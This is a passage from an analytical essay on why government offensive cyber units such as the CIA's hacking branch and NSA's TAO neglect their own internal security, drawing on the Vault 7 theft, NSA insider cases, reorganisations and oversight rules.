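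The history of the review process only partly supports the crowding-out view. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, and that its reviews didn't reach the National Security Council, even though the rules required them to. That looks like neglect by agencies with other priorities, but the one agency that did hold reviews had the most hackers. In *After the Flood* (2026), written with Jason Healey, Daniel also recalls that the NSA's hackers themselves wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. Attackers can evidently care about harm to outsiders, at least when someone asks them about a particular flaw. Decisions about who may open the tool library seldom get the same attention.

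### What is special about offence

Organisations of all kinds neglect security under deadline pressure. Hospital staff share passwords because patients can't wait, and software start-ups get credit for their products rather than for preventing thefts. If crowding out means only this, the offensive mission doesn't explain the neglect. Slayton's judgement that failures of defence are mostly failures of management also suggests a cause that isn't specific to offensive work, since any organisation can be badly managed.

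One reason to expect an offensive unit to keep secrets better than other busy organisations is that its work depends on secrecy. A hospital can keep treating patients after their records leak, but an offensive unit's exploits may stop working once they are public.

The best reply to the claim that offensive units are already experts in secrecy is that hiding on other people's computers is a different skill from guarding their own. When a target discovers an implant, the unit stops receiving intelligence, knows it has failed, and learns to be more careful. If a colleague copies the unit's tool library, however, operations continue as normal and the unit may not find out for a long time, so it learns much more slowly how to protect its own systems.

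Secrecy also removes some of the outside pressure that keeps other organisations careful. A bank that leaks customer records can expect trouble from regulators, insurers and customers, but the victims of a stolen exploit may never find out whose it was. Offensive work also requires exceptions to normal security. Developers need machines on which they can run malicious code without antivirus software deleting it, and they routinely handle files that would cause an emergency in an ordinary company. It must therefore be hard for security staff to tell a theft from a routine transfer.

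Attackers may also trust a closed network too much. For someone who breaks in from outside, a network with no internet connection, inside a guarded building, is among the hardest targets. Attackers may therefore conclude that their own closed network is safe and that further controls inside it are a nuisance. But everyone who works there is already inside it, as the theft at Trenchant showed. The CIA's task force likewise concluded that the agency's hacking unit had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems. If this account is right, offensive units neglect internal security partly because of their experience as attackers, which distinguishes them from hospitals and start-ups.

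One difficulty with this argument is that attackers know especially well that closed networks can be breached, since Stuxnet reached centrifuges at Natanz that had no internet connection. They might conclude that no network is safe, or that getting into a closed one takes more time and money than most adversaries would spend on them. A fair test would compare offensive units with organisations that work under similar deadline pressure and hold equally tempting secrets but don't attack anyone, such as designers of advanced computer chips. If the chip designers lost their secrets just as often, deadline pressure would be enough to explain the losses.

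## The view that protection depends on who has authority over security

On the authority view, knowing how to attack systems protects a unit only if someone outside the mission can set rules, inspect the unit's systems and stop its work. Deadline pressure does less damage when someone who doesn't share the deadline can refuse to waive a security rule.

A small model makes the claim more precise. Suppose a unit's systems have N weaknesses, reviewers find a fraction f of them, and the unit repairs a fraction r of those they find. The number left is:

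N × (1 − f × r)

Suppose a busy unit has 100 weaknesses and repairs only 30 per cent of those it hears about. Ordinary reviewers who find 60 per cent of the weaknesses leave 82 unrepaired, and skilled attackers who find 90 per cent leave 73. If an outsider can insist on repairs and the repair rate rises to 90 per cent, ordinary reviewers leave 46 and skilled attackers leave 19. Attack skill therefore removes nine extra weaknesses at the lower repair rate and 27 at the higher one.

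These invented numbers illustrate where the three views disagree. Proponents of the carry-over view focus mostly on f and assume that people who find weaknesses will get them repaired. On the crowding-out view, an offensive mission lowers r. On the authority view, r depends on who can insist on repairs.

The model leaves out concealment. People who fear that an outsider will shut them down may hide their weaknesses, which lowers f, the share found. In the example with skilled attackers, though, f would have to fall from 90 per cent to below 30 per cent before the outsider did more harm than good.

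### Advising, auditing and halting

A food-safety consultant can advise a restaurant, an inspector can audit it, and an official can close its kitchen. An organisation can grant any one of these powers to advise, audit or halt work without granting the other two.

An adviser can supply knowledge that the unit lacks, often without seeing any of its secrets. But the unit may ignore the advice, as did the organisations that NSA testers revisited after two years. A written rule is only advice if nobody checks whether people follow it. Advice works best when those who ignore it suffer the consequences, but much of the harm from a stolen exploit falls on outsiders.

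An auditor can inspect the unit's systems and report to someone outside it, so managers no longer depend on the unit's own account. But auditors can't fix the problems they find. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden (2020) pointed out that the intelligence agencies' own inspector general had made two new security recommendations the year before, while 20 from earlier reviews remained unaddressed. An audit also describes only the day of the visit, so staff can stop sharing a password for the inspection and start again a week later.

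An official with the power to halt work can take a system out of use, or remove a person's access, until the unit fixes the problem. This gives a manager with a deadline a reason to make the repair, since that may now be the quickest way to meet the deadline. However, an official who can halt work but not audit the unit has to rely on what the unit chooses to report. Halting work can also deprive a government of intelligence it badly needs, so an official who answers to the operational commander will probably be overruled, while one who answers to nobody with an interest in the operation may halt work too readily.

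How quickly someone with authority over security must act depends on the threat. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reports CrowdStrike figures cited by Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024. Intruders needed hours to move from their first foothold to other machines in 2018, but an average of 29 minutes in 2025. An order that has to pass through an agency head won't stop intruders who move that fast, though it could still end the use of a password that staff have shared for years.

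### Joint and separate agencies

Governments have mostly treated authority as a question of whether attackers and defenders should work for the same agency. In December 2013 the President's Review Group, which President Obama appointed after Snowden's leaks, recommended making the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, a separate agency within the Defense Department. It would no longer report through intelligence channels. The panel would have preferred to make it the core of Homeland Security's cyber work but expected Congress to resist.

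The panel's first reason was that hackers who have found a way into a product may not want their colleagues to have it fixed. The panel thought this conflict of interest had worsened as the armed forces adopted the same commercial products as everyone else. Commanders can secretly order their own staff to repair a fault, but a repair can't reach millions of civilian owners without adversaries noticing.

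Its second reason was that successful attacks produce intelligence that senior managers see, while steady defensive work offers "fewer opportunities for dramatic success". This is the crowding-out argument, made here by a panel the president had asked to examine the agencies. The third was that companies and academics didn't trust the NSA to be committed to defence. The panel conceded that experts learn from both attack and defence, and it wanted the two sides to keep working together after the split.

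Obama did not accept the proposal, and the NSA later did the opposite, according to emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, complained that the agency had created two "cylinders of excellence" and built "walls of granite between them". The NSA (2016) then announced a two-year plan, NSA21, which it said would consolidate talent and make the agency more cohesive. The plan moved roughly 3,000 defensive staff into a new Directorate of Operations alongside the spies, according to MeriTalk's *The Driving Forces Behind NSA’s Reorganization*. An NSA veteran, writing in the Christian Science Monitor's *How NSA reorganization could squander remaining trust*, expected the merger to help the agency but hurt its relations with defenders in the private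 sector.

The NSA began to reverse the merger within a few years. In 2019 it gathered much of its defensive work into a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which Rob Joyce later led. In September 2026 the agency's current director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff that it would replace its directorates with five mission centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that current and former officials consider NSA21 a failure. He expects TAO, which the agency recently revived under its old name, to go into global intelligence. The hackers and the cybersecurity staff would then have separate chiefs again, both under Rudd.

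This does not support the case for separation, because the officials complained that NSA21 caused bureaucratic confusion, not that it made the agency's tools easier to steal. The new plan is meant to get intelligence to battlefields sooner rather than to improve internal security, and Rudd told senators that his "first priority is speed". Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but thought its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. The NSA is also recruiting while it sets up the centres, according to Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026). With people changing jobs and newcomers arriving, it would help to have somebody outside the centres check who still has access to what.

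Rudd also leads the military's Cyber Command. The 2013 panel wanted a different person in each job, and President Trump's advisers considered splitting the roles before his second term. Officials dropped the idea in 2025 because they thought it would take up to three years to separate the two organisations and another three to reassemble them, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. That December, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the Cyber Command chief's responsibilities, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The Record also reports that the Senate confirmed Rudd in both posts by 71 votes to 29, with Wyden objecting to his lack of relevant experience.

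Supporters of shared leadership say it makes operations faster and more precise. DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026) reports critics' objections that the two bodies are too powerful for one person to oversee and that open military operations could clash with secret spying. The second objection matters for self-protection because a military attack that uses a spy's technique may reveal it to the target. One leader can settle such a conflict quickly, but no one else at either organisation can overrule a leader who favours the attack. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026), Rudd talked mainly about integrating the two jobs when asked how he would balance them.

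Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of the spy agency GCHQ. The government set it up there in 2016, arguing that GCHQ already had the intelligence and technical skill. The centre has its own chief executive and a public presence that GCHQ lacks, which partly addresses the worry about trust. It mainly advises companies, while regulators handle enforcement.

France separates cyber defense from attack. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, dates from 2009 and belongs to a secretariat that serves the prime minister, while the armed forces and the foreign intelligence service carry out attacks. The French argument for this resembles the Review Group's third reason, which is that hacked companies will more readily open their networks to officials who don't also spy. ANSSI can impose security rules on operators of vital infrastructure and inspect them, so it can do more than advise.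 It still exchanges information with the intelligence services, as the Review Group thought a separate American agency should.

### The exemption from outside rules

In the United States, the dispute most relevant to self-protection is over who may give the intelligence agencies orders about security. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security require federal agencies to adopt particular security measures, but it exempted the intelligence agencies. According to Wyden, Congress expected them to "go above and beyond" what the rest of the government did.

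Wyden's 2020 letter called the exemption a mistake. He attached part of the CIA task force's report on its stolen hacking tools, which found that no single officer had the power to make sure the agency's systems were secure. He also listed basic measures that were still missing:

- **A second proof of identity for internet addresses.** In January 2019, after hackers had hijacked internet addresses around the world, Homeland Security gave agencies ten days to protect the accounts that control their .gov names with multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password. More than a year later the intelligence agencies had not done so.
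- **Protection against forged email.** A standard called DMARC helps mail systems reject messages that falsely claim to come from an organisation. Nearly 80 per cent of federal agencies had adopted it by one count, but the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Director of National Intelligence's own office had not.
- **A second proof of identity on the top-secret network.** According to press reports, the agencies' shared network for top-secret material did not use multi-factor authentication either.

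The email figures are a rare comparison between agencies that had to obey an outsider and agencies that didn't, and they support the authority view. The evidence is limited, though, because Wyden named only three agencies that had failed, and the NSA wasn't one of them. Hackers don't keep their exploits on a public website, so an agency might reasonably give website and email security low priority. The top-secret network's lack of a second proof of identity is more worrying, because requiring one makes a stolen password much less useful.

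The agencies have a reasonable case for some exemption. The CIA's operational units had argued that they needed their own systems for function and speed, and the task force agreed that they often did. A rule written for office computers could break a machine whose purpose is to run malicious code. Secrecy is another reason, because a list of an agency's systems, or a report of a breach, reveals where the secrets are. Civilian agencies have had serious breaches too. In 2015 the government's personnel office discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. But these arguments justify special rules for unusual systems, with inspectors cleared to see them, and do little to explain why the CIA couldn't protect its email from forgery.

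Sen. Ron Wyden asked for answers by 17 July 2020, and his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* urged Congress to reconsider the exemption. Presidents have since moved part of the way towards his position. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) gave agencies 180 days to introduce multi-factor authentication and encryption on their classified and other national security systems. It also let the NSA's director order another agency to take "any lawful action" to protect such a system. That wording seems broad enough to let the director, who is outside the CIA, order it to switch off one of its own systems.

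President Biden's memorandum also left large gaps. Agency heads could grant their own agencies exceptions to several of its requirements. They also had some control over who learned of breaches that could embarrass them. In exceptional cases, they could keep the report of a breach inside the agency to protect sources or an investigation, though the NSA kept some access.

President Trump replaced these rules in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) gives a committee the power to issue directives that agencies must obey. A member of the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee, which consists of the NSA and the chief information officers of the War Department, the intelligence agencies and the federal government. The NSA's director can still issue emergency orders. The NSA may also examine another agency's systems for weaknesses,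 but must first tell that agency's chief information officer. The president's budget office oversees compliance by civilian agencies outside the intelligence community.

The intelligence agencies now have binding rules, though not from Homeland Security. The arrangement is weakest at the NSA. Its director can give the CIA an emergency order as an outsider, but is also responsible for the operations that an order covering TAO's systems would interrupt. Other members of the committee could intervene, but the NSA provides the committee's permanent staff.

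### What would show that separation helps

Most of the arrangements governments argue about were not designed to protect a spy agency's own tools. The NSA's defensive directorate mainly secured the Defense Department's communications. If Obama had moved it out of the NSA, that alone would not have changed who guarded TAO's exploits, and the agency would have had fewer defenders. ANSSI's independence may help protect a French hospital without making the files of France's foreign intelligence service any safer.

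The NSA's history doesn't settle the matter either. Snowden took his documents while attack and defence were in separate directorates. The Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools six months after it announced that it would merge the two. The merger was planned to take two years, so it probably didn't cause the leak. As far as outsiders know, neither Britain, which joins attack and defence, nor France, which separates them, has lost hacking tools on that scale.

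Outside inspectors also increase the number of people who can reach the secrets. If each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a loss, as assumed earlier, adding ten inspectors to a library that 200 people can open would raise the chance of a loss within five years from 63 to 65 per cent. The inspectors would offset this increase if their work cut each person's risk by about 5 per cent. If they joined a compartment of 20 people, the chance would rise from 9.5 to 14 per cent, and they would have to cut each person's risk by a third to offset it.

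Inspection therefore makes the most sense where many people share access, but a unit is also likely to resist it there. Inspection has fewer drawbacks if inspectors don't open the tools. They can still read access lists, check whether anyone reviews the logs, and test whether a portable drive works on a developer's machine.

Counting thefts would be as poor a test of outside authority as it is of security staff, even with twenty units to compare. Suppose 5 per cent of units suffer a theft each year and outside authority halves that rate. Over a decade, ten units without outside authority would suffer an average of five thefts, and ten units with it would suffer an average of 2.5. But more than a fifth of the time, the second group would suffer at least as many thefts as the first by chance.

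Frequent events would provide more useful evidence. An outside tester could plant a harmless decoy among a unit's exploits, have a cleared employee try to copy it, and time how long the unit takes to notice. Auditors could record how many known weaknesses a unit repairs by the deadline, how many exceptions it gets, and who grants them. If the new committee's directives reached some agencies earlier than others, the government could see whether those agencies improved first. The authority view would be hard to defend if units that an outsider can halt made repairs no faster than units that only receive advice.

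## Does knowing the attack lead a unit to block it at home? The CIA's loss of its hacking tools

The theft of the CIA's hacking tools in 2016 is the best-documented case of an offensive unit losing its own secrets. A redacted version of the CIA task force's report on the theft is public, and one of the thief's colleagues explained in open court how their network worked.

The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer in the Center for Cyber Intelligence. His branch wrote tools for operations in which someone could physically reach the target's computer. In the trial transcript, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020), a colleague who testified as Jeremy Weber said this person was often willing to plug in a thumb drive, and sometimes to walk off with the machine. Schulte was the main author of Brutal Kangaroo,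 a set of tools for getting data out of networks with no internet connection. It used thumb drives to carry commands from one machine to another.

The unit built its tools on such a network, called DevLAN. To reach it, staff had to pass armed guards and turnstiles, enter a vault and leave their phones outside. About a hundred people had accounts. But like Trenchant's closed network, it was vulnerable to theft by insiders, because it had no effective limits on removable media such as thumb drives. A staff member could therefore copy the CIA's secrets onto a drive, as Schulte's branch helped recruited foreigners do with their own governments' secrets.

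### How the tools got out

Schulte had fallen out with another developer, and in spring 2016 managers moved the two men to different branches. Weber then took away Schulte's control over a code library that belonged to Schulte's old branch. On 14 April Schulte asked for it back and told Weber that it would happen "one way or another". When Weber refused, Schulte used his administrator privileges to restore his own access. Weber checked the logs, saw the change and immediately told his superiors.

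On Saturday 16 April two system administrators took over the programs that Schulte and Weber had been running, changed the passwords and deleted the old access keys. They first saved a snapshot, a copy of the machines as they stood, in case something went wrong. The snapshot still contained Schulte's old privileges. According to *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he had also secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his rights.

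Just after noon on Wednesday 20 April, Weber emailed the whole group that two of the programs would move to new hardware the following Monday. According to the logs, somebody restored a machine to Saturday's snapshot at 5:35 that afternoon, and seven minutes later somebody opened or copied backup files dating from 3 March. Prosecutors said Schulte did this after the other developers had left, then returned the network to its later state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks from home, and on 5 May he wiped his computer's hard drives.

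The CIA learned of the theft 321 days after it happened, on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools and began publishing them under the name Vault 7. The CIA task force thought the agency might still have been unaware of the theft if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them.

The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because nobody had been recording what users copied, and the task force called its conclusions about the size and timing of the loss educated assumptions. A portable drive that writes 100 megabytes a second would take half an hour to copy the smaller amount, which one person could easily do after hours, and almost four days to copy the larger. Evidence at the trial later pointed to a figure towards the lower end. A passage from emptywheel, which a reader posted under Schneier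 on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* (2020), mentions Schulte's efforts to make sure that one terabyte of data transferred properly.

WikiLeaks published nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget's *CIA unaware of Vault 7 theft until WikiLeaks dump*. The developers stopped using DevLAN that day, the FBI took the equipment away, and the unit had to rebuild many of its tools. Weber called the effect on the unit's work "crippling", and prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

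### What the missing controls would have done

The task force found seven basic controls missing or inadequate. These controls would have worked at different points in the theft, and some would have done little without the others.

Limits on removable media might have stopped the files from leaving the building. The emptywheel passage also mentions evidence that Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his work computer. The unit couldn't have banned them outright, because its developers wrote software that ran from thumb drives and usually delivered finished tools to the CIA's operators on CD. But it could have confined that work to a few machines that held no archives and blocked the ports on the rest.

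Schulte's branch kept a shared password for its main server on an internal web page. Separate administrator passwords would have made it easier to cut off one person and to see who had done what. In January 2015, according to emptywheel's *What is the root user?*, one user of the page wondered whether "security would have a heart attack" on seeing it, and another replied that only the branch could open the page. At least one person in a unit of professional hackers had therefore recognised the weakness more than a year before the theft. Separate passwords might still not have stopped Schulte, because changing a password doesn't necessarily end a session that is already open. Somebody also had to find and close any open sessions.

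Compartmentation would have made the theft smaller, but most of the unit's sensitive tools were not in compartments. Weber testified that Schulte could see everything that WikiLeaks published, though not everyone in the group could. The backups made this worse by putting copies of the branches' work in one place. Even with compartments, Schulte could have stolen the tools he was working on. For compartments to work, the unit would also have needed administrators who weren't developers, because an administrator who controls the backups can often get around restrictions on the live system.

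The unit had been meaning to make that change. Weber said running the servers was an extra duty that distracted him and Schulte from projects with deadlines. They wanted the branch responsible for infrastructure to take over, and the subject came up about once a month. But that branch had too few people, and a specialist it hired for the job left after a couple of weeks.

A rule deleting backups after a month would have removed the seven-week-old backup that Schulte copied, but he could have taken a newer one. The task force made the broader complaint that users could reach historical data indefinitely. If the unit had moved abandoned projects and old versions elsewhere, a thief would have found fewer clues about past operations.

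User activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what people do on a system to detect misuse. The task force thought such monitoring could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. Schulte had sent the files by 5 May, so investigators had at most 15 days to stop him. An alarm after that date would still have given the CIA up to ten months to withdraw its tools before WikiLeaks published anything, and with a record of the copying, the CIA would have known which tools to withdraw first.

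Auditing the servers would have preserved the evidence. DevLAN did keep logs, and Weber used them to catch Schulte restoring his own access. But an administrator could delete them, and nobody seems to have noticed when hundreds disappeared. A stronger system would immediately copy each entry to a machine administrators couldn't alter and raise an alarm if the entries stopped.

Planning for a leak would have reduced the damage. The task force criticised the unit for building weapons without preparing "mitigation packages" in case outsiders learned of them. Such a package might list where a tool is running, how to remove it and what could replace it. Without such packages, Weber and about ten others spent a week of very long days just reading WikiLeaks's first release. IOL reports that the agency shut down some intelligence operations.

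### Warning signs and verdicts

Managers had known for months that Schulte was in conflict with his colleagues. He had sought a local court order against the other developer and had sworn at his branch chief when told to stay out of a meeting. Most people who quarrel at work don't steal anything, so these were weak signs of a threat. A much stronger sign was that he restored access his superiors had removed. The agency warned him afterward but let him keep working on the network. The task force found that medical staff, personnel, security, counterintelligence and line managers didn't always share what they knew. Security reviews concentrated on privileged users of the central office network and left out those on mission systems, including the developers who wrote the hacking tools.

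Prosecutors needed two trials to convict Schulte of the theft. FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* reports that in March 2020 a jury found him guilty of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, but the case otherwise ended in a mistrial. The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials* reports that he represented himself at the retrial and again denied being WikiLeaks's source. In July 2022 the second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking. Judge Jesse Furman later upheld those verdicts and called the evidence "more than sufficient", according to myMotherLode.

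The defence used the network's weaknesses to argue that someone other than Schulte could have reached the backups. Prosecutors said that one of his colleagues couldn't have copied them because he had never had the right administrator privileges. emptywheel (2020) published a reply from the defence's expert, Steve Bellovin, who said that anyone with a working login to one particular machine could have reached the backups, and that the colleague had one. Weber had testified that ordinary users could not. At the retrial, the judge told Schulte that he had already drawn out so much testimony about DevLAN's vulnerabilities that he might not need more witnesses on them, according to a transcript from the Calyx Institute. It isn't clear how much this influenced the first jury, but it is harder to prove who took a secret when many people can reach it and share passwords.

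A third jury convicted Schulte in 2023 of offences involving images of child sexual abuse. In February 2024 Furman sentenced him to 40 years in prison, most of it for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). RCFP's *A record sentence in the ‘Vault 7’ leak case* describes the sentence as the longest so far for disclosing national defence information in a case that did not involve traditional spying for another state.

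### What the CIA changed

The task force recommended special protection for zero-days and offensive tools because it judged them exceptionally vulnerable and the threat to them exceptionally high. It wanted the agency to separate knowledge, tools and people, using different rooms and networks as well as written rules, and to enforce a strict need to know. This would have reversed the unit's practice of letting developers share widely, and it would have meant treating an exploit as more sensitive than most documents with the same classification.

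Little public evidence shows how far the CIA followed this advice. Weber testified that the agency eventually replaced DevLAN with another network, but he didn't describe the new network's security. The CIA had begun handing the servers over to full-time administrators before the theft, in response to Schulte's abuse of his privileges.

More recent announcements mainly concern operations. Otto (2026), in *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reports a speech by the agency's deputy director. Ellis said the CIA had raised the Center for Cyber Intelligence to a full mission centre, which gives hacking more priority and resources, and credited the centre with helping American forces find the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The agency has also created a Directorate of Mission Systems, which could in principle take over securing the systems that operational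 units had been running themselves. However, Ellis described its purpose as delivering technology "rapidly and efficiently". The CIA used to take two or three years on average to bring new technology into use, and now aims to acquire it within six months. None of this shows that security has suffered, and a public speech is unlikely to describe internal controls. But the pressure for speed that the task force blamed in 2017 evidently remains.

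### How the case bears on the three views

The theft is strong evidence against the idea that attackers automatically apply their knowledge to their own defence. Schulte's branch knew how to steal data from a closed network with a thumb drive, yet its own closed network was open to the same attack. The cleanup on 16 April is almost as strong a piece of evidence. Weber testified that the branch's tools often installed a back door on a target's computer so that the CIA could get in again later. When the unit removed Schulte's access, it needed to check whether he had left himself a way back in, but the administrators missed the one he had left.

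Schulte's skill at attack also helped him steal the tools. He knew how to restore a machine to an earlier state, use it and cover his tracks, and he had helped set up the backups. A unit full of people with such abilities needs stronger internal controls than an ordinary office.

The unit may have protected what it valued most, which would support the carry-over view. When developers finished a tool, a separate team stored the final version and its source code in a folder called Gold. Weber, who administered other parts of the network, didn't believe he had access to it. The task force concluded, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have this folder. It was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to carry away. WikiLeaks had also published older material when newer versions in Gold would have been easier to use. But WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small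 part of what it held, so the conclusion could be wrong. Even if it is right, the folder's size may have protected it as much as any security measure did.

If the task force is right about Gold, the unit had the means to protect its secrets and used them selectively. The crowding-out view plausibly explains why. Developers rarely needed the finished copies, so locking them away barely slowed their work. They used the live code and shared notes every day, and Weber joked in an email that "the pitchforks come out" when the servers holding them went down. The task force similarly judged that the unit as a whole had too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security.

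However, the offensive mission can't be the whole explanation. The task force found that other mission systems at the CIA also lacked user activity monitoring, and warned that the agency might not notice a theft from most of them. If units with different jobs had the same gap, the cause was probably how the agency ran mission systems in general. The missing controls also didn't make a theft inevitable, because someone still had to want to steal the files.

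The best support for the authority view comes from the central office network, which did have user activity monitoring. The CIA had been an early leader in securing that network, but let the owners of mission systems decide how, or whether, to police themselves. The comparison is useful because both networks belonged to the same agency and faced many of the same adversaries, but it is imperfect because office computers are easier to monitor than machines that have to run malicious code. The task force also blamed the slow spread of monitoring on cultural resistance and choices about resources.

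The handover of the servers also supports the authority view. It had been under discussion for months, but the administrators took over the programs within two days once senior managers insisted. Those managers belonged to the unit, though, so the order didn't have to come from outside. An independent official might have given it before anyone abused his privileges.

Another finding fits poorly with the authority view. DevLAN met all the agency's requirements at the time, and the agency had certified and accredited it. An inspector who enforced every rule would therefore have passed it, even though it lacked user activity monitoring. Authority over security is of little use if the rules are too weak, and writing better ones takes someone who can imagine how a thief would behave. The unit employed many such people, and asking a few of them to plan a theft from DevLAN before anyone wrote its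 rules would have been a good use of their skill.

The task force deserves some trust because it criticised its own agency so severely. But it was investigating a known theft, and investigators who look for bad habits after a theft will usually find some. The CIA case shows that a unit can know an attack intimately and remain open to it, but we can't infer from it how often that happens. Hackers elsewhere may have recognised the danger of their own thumb drives and blocked the ports without the public hearing about it.

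## Are known weaknesses repaired? The NSA's insiders and contractors

Unlike the CIA's hackers before 2016, the NSA had a theft of its own to learn from. Edward Snowden copied its documents on a huge scale in 2012 and 2013, and the agency responded with a list of 40 repairs. Congress later had auditors check some of them, so outsiders can see what an elite agency did about known weaknesses.

### Four insiders

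Snowden worked in Hawaii for two NSA contractors in turn. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. The theft became public in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish some of the documents.

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies, which assigned him to several government agencies. He took secret material home from the late 1990s until August 2016, when FBI agents arrested him and seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it secret. Politico later reported that researchers at Kaspersky had received odd Twitter messages, linked them to Martin and told the NSA. Prosecutors never accused him of giving the material to anyone. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

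Nghia Pho was a developer in the NSA's TAO. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* says that he took top-secret papers and files home from 2010 until March 2015. He told the court that he wanted to work from home and earn a promotion (Associated Press, 2018). Press accounts say the NSA started looking for a leak in 2015 after Israeli spies, who had broken into Kaspersky's network, saw American hacking tools there.

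Admiral Rogers, the NSA's director, wrote to the judge in Pho's case that the agency had lost control of a "tremendous volume" of collection tools, which Pho had kept on devices connected to the internet (NSA 2018). He wrote that this left the agency "no choice but to abandon certain important initiatives". Accounting for everything Pho had exposed also took staff away from developing new ways to spy. Rogers didn't say that anyone stole the tools from Pho's house. He explained that once the government loses control of secret material, it must often treat it as compromised, so an agency can lose the use of a tool without ever learning whether a rival has it. Rogers was writing to influence Pho's sentence and had reason to stress the harm. Prosecutors asked for 96 months, according to CyberScoop, and Pho got 66.

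Reality Winner worked as a linguist for a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia. In May 2017 she printed a single report, on Russian attempts to hack the American election system, and mailed it to the news site The Intercept. Its reporters showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Investigators found from records that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days.

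As far as the public record shows, journalists, a Russian security company and foreign spies raised the alarm in these cases, and the NSA's own monitoring never did. The logs let investigators identify Winner quickly once somebody else had pointed out the leak, but they would have been less useful against somebody who copied files and told nobody.

After the NSA began its repairs in June 2013, Pho kept taking material home for another 21 months and Martin for more than three years. emptywheel's *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence* (2018) adds that Winner was able to put a thumb drive into a top-secret computer at Fort Meade, the agency's headquarters, a year after the NSA discovered Pho.

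The Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016, two weeks before Martin's arrest. They started with exploits for firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network, and in April 2017 released exploits for Microsoft Windows, which foreign hackers soon reused. Nobody has publicly established where the group got the tools. An insider may have supplied them, a thief may have found a copy that someone like Martin or Pho kept at home, or an NSA hacker may have left them on a foreign computer during an operation. Investigators suspected Martin, but prosecutors charged him only with keeping secret material. How the tools got out matters for self-protection, because tighter control of employees would not protect tools left on a foreign computer.

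### Contractors

Snowden, Martin and Winner were all contractors. Agencies use contractors because a company can supply a specialist sooner than a government can hire one, pay that person more than a civil servant earns, and withdraw them when the project ends. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies needed many more people quickly, and contracts were the easiest way to get them.

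Much of the work that agencies contract out is running computers, and administrators need system permissions that most intelligence analysts never get. A company hired to keep the servers running may therefore have staff who can reach more secrets than the officials they serve.

Contracting also divides responsibility. The government decides whether a person may see secrets, the company employs and supervises that person, and the agency controls the network. A manager who notices a colleague behaving oddly may not know which of the three to tell, and a company that reports one of its own people may lose a fee. Martin kept changing employers, so probably none of them saw his whole record.

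The NSA's Office of the Inspector General has found the agency's supervision of contractors weak. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), covering October 2021 to March 2022, describes a review which found that contractors testing wireless equipment may have been doing work reserved for government officials. An audit of contracts found the NSA's system for overseeing them ineffective and questioned about $227 million in labour charges, though managers later let almost all of the charges stand. An agency that has trouble checking what its contractors worked on will probably also have trouble noticing when they look at files they don't need, although overcharging is not itself a security breach.

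Equipment purchases are a more direct problem, because they can bring unapproved machines onto the network. In 2011 the inspector general found that contractors and parts of the NSA could buy computer equipment and software without the required approval. Eleven years later, according to the next *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), for April to September, the agency had introduced an automatic check on software purchases but was still working on one for hardware. It had also not yet written the approval requirement into its contracts, because that depended on finishing the checks.

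None of this shows that contractors leak more often than employees. Contractors held roughly a third of American top-secret clearances in 2012. If they were also a third of the people with access at the NSA, and no more likely than anyone else to take secrets, the chance that at least three out of four cases would involve contractors is:

4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9, or about 11 per cent

If half the people with access were contractors, the chance of finding at least three contractors among the four cases would be 31 per cent. Adding Joshua Schulte, a CIA employee when he took the agency's tools, makes it three contractors out of five. With him included, the chance rises to 21 per cent if a third of those with access were contractors. The cases are few and include only people the government caught and named.

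The distinction between employees and contractors is also not always clear, because people move between the two groups. Snowden had been a CIA employee before he became a contractor. Winner was still in the Air Force when she used the thumb drive at Fort Meade. Pho, the employee among the four, did some of the worst damage because he took hacking tools. Replacing every contractor with an employee would clarify who was responsible for supervision, but just as many people would have access.

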